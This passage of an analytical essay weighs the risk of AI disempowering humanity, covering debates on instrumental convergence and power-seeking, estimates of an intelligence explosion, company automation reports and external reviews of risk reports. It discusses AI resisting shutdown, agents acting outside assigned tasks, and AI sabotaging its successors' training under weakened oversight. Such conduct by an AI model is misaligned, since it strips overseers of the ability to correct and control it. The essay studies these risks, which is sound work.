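This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the natural course of events. Workers who are losing their livelihoods can still vote, and they have strong reason to do so while their votes count. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the companies gaining from AI would use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and that AI might make it harder for people to coordinate. Resistance might fail for these reasons, but they don't show that it probably would. Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed either. He expects the future to branch in many directions, and some forms of social conflict could themselves be disastrous.

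### Whether AI would want that much power

Carlsmith's argument has a different problem, because it requires some AI systems to seek power on an enormous scale. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things, such as money, information and staying switched on, are useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would probably pursue them. An AI system whose goal is to prove theorems could use money to rent more computers, and it can't prove anything if someone switches it off.

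Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that this idea is too weak to support the conclusion. Power may help many kinds of agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Agents that do pursue power may also want only a little of it, just as most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world.

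Thorstad thinks the argument therefore needs a much stronger thesis, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. It holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power. He argues that the leading defences of this thesis fail, but he doesn't claim to prove it false.

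One defence is that training often gives AI goals that nobody intended. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but doubts they would grow into a willingness to disempower humanity. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals but would be harmless.

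He also tried a well-known thought experiment on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as absurdly as the old stories suggest, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it had the opportunity to take power. Carlsmith doesn't think good behaviour in tests settles the matter, because a system can know what people want to hear without having the goals they want it to have.

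The other defence is mathematical. Suppose an AI system can either let people switch it off or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. If its preferences among the three outcomes are random, being switched off comes first a third of the time, so it resists the other two-thirds of the time. With 99 other outcomes to choose from, it would resist 99% of the time. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, much more generally, that keeping options open is the best choice for "most" goals.

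Thorstad replies that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also doubts that we can learn much about real AI systems by counting outcomes. Suppose designers replaced the "off" state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, which a system could move between but never leave. By the same reasoning, most systems would choose to count sheep forever, and the danger would be easy to remove. If a clever system would avoid those states anyway, then the number of outcomes doesn't determine its choices.

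An AI system's goals, like a person's, aren't picked at random either. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. A person with those preferences reversed is mathematically possible, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became one. Training shapes an AI system's goals too, though imperfectly.

### A partial defence of instrumental convergence

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and to similar criticism from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and gives four precise definitions of this. On all four, an agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and on three it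 is more likely to.

However, many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, because its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first, because it can be certain to avoid that outcome. We can't tell which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

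The difficulty largely disappears when an agent could gain almost complete control, because such control would help with nearly any goal. Suppose an agent values complete control at 1, a failed attempt to gain it at 0, and leaving things as they are at 0.5. It does better on average by trying if its chance of success is above 50%. If it values leaving things as they are at 0.95, the chance has to be above 95%.

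Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to tell us more about AI that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and relatively little about AI in a world with many competing powers. An intelligence explosion would matter here if it put one system far ahead, because that would create the kind of opportunity in which his result is most informative. If many systems improved slowly together, each would have less to gain from trying to take over and more to lose. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an explosion, but instrumental convergence, one of its main supports, is weaker without one.

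Carlsmith can also reply that his argument doesn't require a wide range of AI systems to seek catastrophic amounts of power. His fourth premise is only that some of them do, and with many companies building AI, a few systems might be enough to cause serious damage. But this makes his fifth premise harder to defend, since a few rogue systems would face opposition from people and all the other AI systems.

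None of this shows that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Tarsney says he hasn't argued for that, and he is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument about power-seeking. Thorstad's objection should therefore lower some people's credence in Carlsmith's third premise. If that credence falls from 40% to 10% and the others stay the same, the overall probability falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. Gradual disempowerment would be just as likely as before, because it doesn't depend on AI seeking power.

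## How likely an explosion is on present evidence

Most of the quantitative evidence is about whether progress would accelerate if AI took over AI research. Economists who work on this question usually try to estimate the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI's effective research workforce doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### Why 1 is the dividing line

Suppose AI does all the research, the company's stock of computers stays the same, and the company has done 100 units of research so far. Doubling that total takes another 100 units, and doubling it again takes 200. If, by the end of the first doubling, better software lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, the second doubling takes as long as the first, and r is 1. If the company can run more than twice as many, r is above 1 and progress accelerates.

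Small differences in r have little effect after one round but a large effect after ten. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.9 | 16 hours | 13 months |

The 16 hours can't be taken literally, because Chan and colleagues point out that a training run can last three months or more. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but it's unclear how far that can go. A minimum time for each round of improvement limits how short the doublings can get. Ord made the same objection to the infinity in Bostrom's equation.

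The value of r determines how the pace of research changes after AI takes it over, but not the starting pace, which could be very fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher eight hours. That is equivalent to a workforce of 20 million, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. So even if r is below 1, there could be a large burst of progress before it slows, unless most of the 20 million duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments to finish.

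### Estimates from past AI research

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast research effort grew, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort. Their central estimates for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and values above 1 imply acceleration. But the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

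Chan and colleagues average the central estimates of r, which gives about 1.4, and calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if r stayed at that value and nothing else slowed progress. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and within about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

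The 17-month forecast depends on other details of the model as well as r. The averages also imply that doubling the research effort at any one time multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. In most models the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the rate exactly doubled and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which most people would still call an explosion.

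Problems with the data could also bias estimates of r in either direction. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that became part of nearly every modern language model. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at companies, so including it might raise r. On the other hand, computing power grew enormously over the same years, and some of the gains credited to software may have needed bigger computers. If so, the estimates of r are too high for an explosion in which hardware stays fixed.

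Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff instead of counting papers. From late 2022, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power makes up two-thirds of research input, total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96.

They then make a correction that matters more than any of these differences. In a software-driven explosion, AI labour grows but the computers available for experiments don't. If labour accounts for only a third of research input, and extra labour can partly make up for the shortage of computers, every estimate of r has to be divided by three. That lowers the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the others fall further. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much AI research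 needs computing power for experiments.

### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers by looking at companies' behaviour. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. A company that can easily replace researchers with computers should have bought far more computing power per researcher over that period, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should have hardly changed the ratio.

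They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The result depends entirely on how they describe an experiment:

- If only the total amount of computing power matters, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58. Anything above 1 means that the inputs replace each other fairly easily, so a flood of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computers.
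- If what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires progress to feed on itself so strongly that it would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. An explosion can therefore look plausible or nearly ruled out, depending on which of two reasonable descriptions of an experiment one chooses.

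The pessimistic estimate rests on particularly weak evidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume it is always a third of the companies' training compute, a ratio taken from one 2024 news report about OpenAI. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the result "badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The definitions differ, but the gap is so large that it is hard to trust either version much.

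Some separate evidence suggests that large experiments matter. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to find and validate. However, developers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI researchers might get better at doing so. The need for large experiments is the most serious unresolved objection to a software-driven explosion. It is a better objection than Thorstad's general point that ideas get harder to find, which r already reflects.

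### Whether an explosion has already begun

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, ask whether progress would keep accelerating today if companies stopped adding people and computers. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, progress keeps accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since companies began using AI agents that write code.

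Compounded over ten points, gains of 15% per point would multiply research productivity by four, while gains of 9% would multiply it by 2.4. So an explosion probably hasn't started. But the 9% figure is based on gains engineers reported and appears to be rising, so the group does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Crossing the threshold might still produce only a brief acceleration, because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of its own development than others, particularly the parts where a computer can quickly check the result. Suppose that two necessary processes each take half the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other, training still takes just over half as much computing power as before.

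### Two conditions that must both hold

The most informative estimate so far is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI. Tadepalli objects that the usual models treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

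Tadepalli divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on the tasks AI can already do. Each has its own returns to research effort, and an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does more and more work on the tasks it can already do, but the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. A company that can write a million programs a day gains little if people still have to choose which ones to test. If only capability improves quickly, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across them, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. The smaller of the two returns therefore sets the long-run pace, however large the other is.

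Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining four measurements of how fast AI becomes more efficient to train or run at a fixed level of performance. The combined estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Research staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these factors is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

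The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This measure is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that better software accounts for 46% of the growth and more computing power for the rest. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a human. Together, these estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

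Both central estimates are above 1, so it would be easy to conclude that an explosion is likely. But both are uncertain, and an explosion needs both to be above 1 at once. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
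| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The capability returns exceed 1 in 85% of simulations, and the efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56%. An explosion requires both, and both exceed 1 less often than either one does, as must be the case unless one condition guarantees the other. The median of the smaller return is 0.99, just below the threshold, even though each return has a median above it. Anyone who looked only at how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks would therefore be far too confident of an explosion.

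### What the 49% measures

The 49% is the share of simulations that meet the two conditions, given the model and the ranges Tadepalli chose. Tadepalli writes that it "is not the probability" of an explosion. Running more simulations would make the percentage more precise but no more accurate as a forecast.

Other defensible choices give different answers. Half the weight in the efficiency estimate goes to a study of the falling price of running AI. Using that study alone raises the central efficiency returns from 1.07 to 1.36. Counting computers for experiments as part of research input, as Ho and Whitfill do, lowers them to 0.80. The data are also thin. The estimate of how research tasks vary in length depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, while many real research projects take months.

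The model also omits several things that could matter more than any of its inputs:

- **Experiments.** Computing power enters only as a way to run AI researchers. If Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is right, a shortage of large experiments could stop an explosion in simulations that count as having one.
- **Superhuman research judgement.** If AI became much better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that task. Some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion.
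- **Full automation.** People always keep some share of the tasks in the model. If AI took over all of them, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of simulations.

Another problem is that the 49% includes very slow accelerations. At a return of 1.07, cumulative research would have to double 47 times before progress became ten times as fast. If the first doubling took six months, this would take more than nine years, and efficiency would have to improve by a factor of more than a hundred trillion. Something would surely stop the acceleration before then. Yet a simulation with a return of 1.07 counts as an explosion and one with 0.99 doesn't, even though the two would be nearly impossible to tell apart for years.

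An explosion that compresses years of progress into months needs a return well above 1. If the simulated returns roughly follow a log-normal distribution, as the published ranges suggest, only about a fifth of simulations reach the return of 1.4 used in the 17-month calculation. The model therefore gives considerably less support to the kind of explosion that worries people most than the 49% figure suggests. The 20% figure isn't a reliable forecast either, because the same omissions apply to it.

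### Reports from inside the companies

Companies have better data than outside economists but have published only parts of it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its systems. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. AI's share of research and development work reached 26% in August. Even so, Anthropic wrote in its June report, *When AI builds itself*, that it had not yet built an AI system that designs its own successor and that such a system was "not inevitable".

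Writing eight times as much code doesn't make overall progress eight times faster. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much as it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. If employees really were working four times as fast, ten times that would be a fortyfold speed-up, which Redwood expects would do much more than double progress. Redwood guesses that a fivefold speed-up of human labour would be enough, so a fourfold gain would already be close. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that employees overestimate how much time AI saves them.

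The capability scores are hard to interpret as well. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks at Anthropic's own trend up to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Progress sped up 1.9 times if the faster trend begins with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times if it begins with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure rests on a jump over two months, which is poor evidence of a lasting change in pace, though it is good evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually strong.

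Other companies' statements are vaguer. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google as reporting that it uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. Neither company says what share of the work AI does alone, so their statements can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic produced that figure by sorting its research into 378 task categories, weighting them by the staff time they take and rating how far AI had automated each, but it published only aggregate shares.

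Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI companies have reason to want investors to believe in their technology, so an admission like this deserves extra weight.

Together, the reports are strong evidence that AI now does a large share of the coding and a growing share of the research, but much weaker evidence that the returns to that research exceed 1. A company could automate 90% of its work and only double its pace of progress, with no further acceleration after that.

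### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often a shortage of computing power.

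The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. The team interviewed 25 of the 182 people it invited, about one in seven, and people who find the subject interesting were presumably more likely to agree. The team found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. The interviews also didn't produce a probability for each participant, so readers can't calculate an average.

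The participants' answers help explain why people disagree. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched progress first-hand and seen earlier objections fail. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join the companies, so it's hard to know how much of the company researchers' confidence comes from better information.

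Large surveys reach more people but give less insight into their reasons. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey in which researchers expressed sympathy for a weakened explosion argument. AI did almost none of the research on AI at the time, so the survey is better evidence that the idea was already respectable than of how likely an explosion is now.

More recent forecasts often concern automation rather than an explosion. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that predicts 99% automation of AI research in around 2032. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted that AI progress will speed up in the coming years, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Clark's claim is weaker than a prediction of an explosion, because progress could become twice as fast and then stay at that speed.

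Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is more skeptical overall. It predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it now does badly, without becoming intelligent enough to transform whole fields, and that software development will remain largely subject to the same constraints. The prediction about reliability fits what has happened to coding, but it is not yet clear whether the predicted limits will hold.

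Present evidence doesn't support a precise probability. If AI comes to do nearly all AI research, putting the chance of an explosion below 10% or above 90% would require a strong reason to think that experiments or some other bottleneck will or won't prevent it, and present measurements don't provide one in either direction. The overall chance must also allow for the possibility that full automation takes decades or never comes.

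### The measurements that would change the estimate most

In Tadepalli's model, better data on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would do the most to reduce uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the rate interacts with the other inputs. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

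By contrast, measuring more precisely how quickly AI learns to do longer tasks would remove almost none of the uncertainty. This trend gets much of the attention, and several of the people Field and colleagues interviewed named it as the thing to watch. It is a good guide to when AI might take over research. But the capability condition already holds in most simulations, so a steeper trend would barely change the odds of an explosion afterwards.

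The model leaves out experiments, so its ranking omits the value of knowing whether they limit progress, which could easily matter as much as efficiency. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If researchers with little computing power did nearly as well as those with a lot, and their results held up at scale, the main objection to an explosion would become much weaker.

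Few besides the leading companies can afford tests at the largest scale. These companies could also publish figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast the efficiency of their own systems is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI to do research. They could find no public data on that last kind of spending.

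## How much an explosion would raise the risk

Even if companies published all of those figures and economists agreed that an explosion had a 50% chance, nobody would know how much it would raise the risk of catastrophe. That depends on the difference between P(D|E), the risk with an explosion, and P(D|not E), the risk without one. Estimating that difference requires other evidence, such as how fast legislators can act or whether people can rely on one AI system to check another.

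The gap in risk between futures with and without an early explosion also depends on the date by which the risk is measured. Suppose that superintelligence leads to catastrophe half the time, however it arrives, and that nothing else does. By 2035, it might exist in 90% of futures with an early explosion and 10% of futures without one. The risks would then be 45% and 5%, a gap of 40 percentage points. By 2100, it might exist in 95% and 75% of those futures, so the risks would be 47.5% and 37.5%, a gap of only 10 points. Two people who agree on all these numbers could therefore quote very different gaps if one is thinking about 2035 and the other about 2100.

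Slower progress might also make superintelligence itself safer. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods" (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). On this view, slower progress helps only if people use the extra time to find much better methods, or to stop.

### Less time to adapt and to learn

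Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion could add to the risk. One is that AI's capabilities could grow faster than society can respond. AI that helps with biological attacks or hacking would arrive years early, possibly before laws and defences are ready. People would also have less time to agree not to build something.

The problem is worse in some fields than in others. In computer security, AI can look for weaknesses and help repair them, so attack and defence might speed up together, although organisations still have to install the repairs. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Chan and colleagues add that AI could become good at biology before there are adequate safeguards against misuse.

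Carlsmith worries that an intelligence explosion would leave people less time to learn from each failure. Suppose a company and its regulator need six months to investigate an incident and fix the cause. At today's pace, AI is half a year more advanced by then. At ten times that pace, it has made what would now be five years of progress, and the fix may be for a kind of system that nobody uses any more.

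At the present pace of AI progress, people do learn from failures. After AI agents acted outside their assigned tasks in several incidents in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, according to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. It is less clear that they would slow down during an explosion, when a month's delay could set a company back by most of a year's progress at today's pace.

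### Fewer people watching

Automating research could also weaken human oversight. As AI takes over more of the work, people see fewer of the experiments and have fewer chances to notice problems. Later they may lose the expertise to recognise a problem even when they see it. They could ask other AI systems to check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. An AI system with the wrong goals could then sabotage the training of its successors, passing an undetected problem on to every later model.

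Competition makes this more likely. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected people to become the bottleneck in research and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

However, most of this danger comes from automation, which can happen without causing an explosion. Even if progress slowed, people would still have stopped reading the code. Weak oversight therefore raises P(D|not E) as well as P(D|E). It widens the gap between them only to the extent that faster progress weakens oversight further, for example because nobody has time to examine one model before the next replaces it.

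### Weaker checks on power

States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another as long as none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. An explosion could end that balance. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leader's progress became ten times as fast and rivals remained four months behind, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. A state might turn a lead like that into a decisive military advantage, and rivals who expected this might attack first.

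Similar dangers exist within a country. A group with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade or manipulate key officials. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, but would need fewer of them if AI did their jobs.

The secrecy is plausible. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for internal use, and only four expected a public release. The usual reasons were that a release would help competitors and that the company's computers would be more valuable for its own research.

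A dictatorship that lasted only twenty years wouldn't count towards D. AI might make a regime much harder to overthrow, but that is an extra premise, and much of this risk depends on it.

### How speed could help, or do less harm

AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues report that it has already produced better solutions than human experts did to one safety research problem. If safety and capabilities research both became ten times as fast, it might seem that the same things would happen, only sooner.

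An intelligence explosion could make safeguards arrive too late if AI can't speed up everything that safety requires. Suppose that, at today's pace, dangerous AI is eight years away and safeguards need four years of research, plus a year of testing and legislation that AI can't shorten. The safeguards would then be ready three years early. If all research becomes ten times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in just under ten months, but the safeguards take about five months of research plus the fixed year, so they are seven months late. With these numbers, the safeguards come first as long as research speeds up less than fourfold. They also come first at any speed if people can finish the testing and legislation before research speeds up, which is a good reason to start that work now.

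Slow physical processes can also protect people. AI may design a weapon in an afternoon, but somebody still has to obtain the materials and build it. The experiments and supply chains that would delay new medicines would delay many new weapons too. These delays offer less protection against hacking and persuasion, which need no factories, or against a virus that a small laboratory can make.

The spread of AI could preserve checks on power if rivals caught up quickly, and AI might make the world more stable in fields where defence is easier than attack. A slow transition also exposes people to danger for longer. A 0.5% annual risk adds up to about 14% over thirty years, while a 4% annual risk adds up to about 8% over two.

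An explosion might also come after good work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose the risk from an explosion is 5% if that work has succeeded and 40% if it hasn't. With a 60% chance of success, the overall risk given an explosion, P(D|E), is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%. If the risk without an explosion is 8%, an explosion raises the risk by 11 points on average, but one that follows successful work lowers it by 3 points. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment before starting an explosion could reasonably think that an explosion would add almost no risk or even reduce it.

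An explosion would probably raise the risk, because much of what AI can't speed up is part of the defence against it, including elections, court cases and negotiations between countries. None of these arguments shows whether the increase would be 3 percentage points or 40.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment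 training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

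A jump in capabilities would remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low. It would also weaken some of Anthropic's other reasons. For example, Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. This is sensible when each model resembles the one before, but much less so if several years of progress separate them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and behaviour could change suddenly with scale. If a model had hidden misalignment throughout, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe.

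This doesn't show that more capable models will have the wrong goals, or that the gap is large. Capabilities will probably keep rising without an explosion, and the same reassurance will eventually disappear. Slower progress would give people time to find a better reason for reassurance, but the evidence that they would use that time well is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) endorsed that conclusion, partly because of the models' limited capabilities. A year later, limited capabilities were still the main reason for confidence.

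Reviews also take time. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. By then Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If progress were ten times faster than it is today, sixteen weeks would produce about three years' worth of progress at today's pace, and a warning that late would be nearly useless.

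### Forecasts for fast and slow progress

Most surveys ask only for the total risk, so few forecasts show how it differs between fast and slow progress. One exception is the survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which ran in May and June 2026. For many questions, the institute asked people to assume a particular scenario for AI progress, so that it could partly identify the risk that rapid progress adds. Experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) thought that AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050, though not necessarily an existential catastrophe.

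Forecasts like these still don't measure the gap directly. A scenario for rapid progress describes how capable AI becomes, and AI could become that capable without an explosion. The scenarios may also differ in more than speed. If progress is rapid partly because governments are careless, that carelessness would also add to the risk, and the difference between the two forecasts would exaggerate how much slower progress alone would reduce it.

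An earlier study of biological risks suggests a better design. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if language models reached certain levels of ability or if governments or companies took certain precautions. The experts predicted a substantial increase in risk if the models did well enough on particular tests. In a similar study of an intelligence explosion, each person could estimate four probabilities: the risk with and without an explosion, each with and without good safeguards. The answers would show whether people fear the speed itself or expect less care to be taken during a fast transition.

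The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the total risk. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The chance of an explosion, P(E), times the chance that it would lead to catastrophe, P(D|E), can't be larger than the total. A sceptic who gives an explosion a 10% chance must therefore think that it would lead to catastrophe at most 1.2% of the time. One who puts P(D|E) at 30% can give an explosion no more than a 0.4% chance. That would be hard to defend on present evidence, so anyone who accepts the sceptics' total has to argue that an explosion would be very unlikely to lead to catastrophe.

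### When the chance of an explosion decides the total

By the law of total probability, the total risk is P(D|not E) plus P(E) times the gap between P(D|E) and P(D|not E). In this grid, P(D|not E) is always 10%, and the numbers are again only illustrations.

| Gap | Total if P(E) is 10% | Total if P(E) is 50% | Total if P(E) is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points (P(D\|E) is 13%) | 10.3% | 11.5% | 12.7% |
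| 40 points (P(D\|E) is 50%) | 14% | 30% | 46% |

If an explosion would raise the risk by 3 percentage points, someone who is nearly sure of an explosion and someone who nearly dismisses it differ by only 2.4 points in their estimates of the total risk. If it would raise the risk by 40 points, they differ by 32.

The size of the gap matters most to people who expect an explosion. The two gaps give totals less than 4 points apart at a P(E) of 10%, but more than 33 points apart at 90%. Someone that confident of an explosion would therefore learn more from studying its dangers than from refining P(E).

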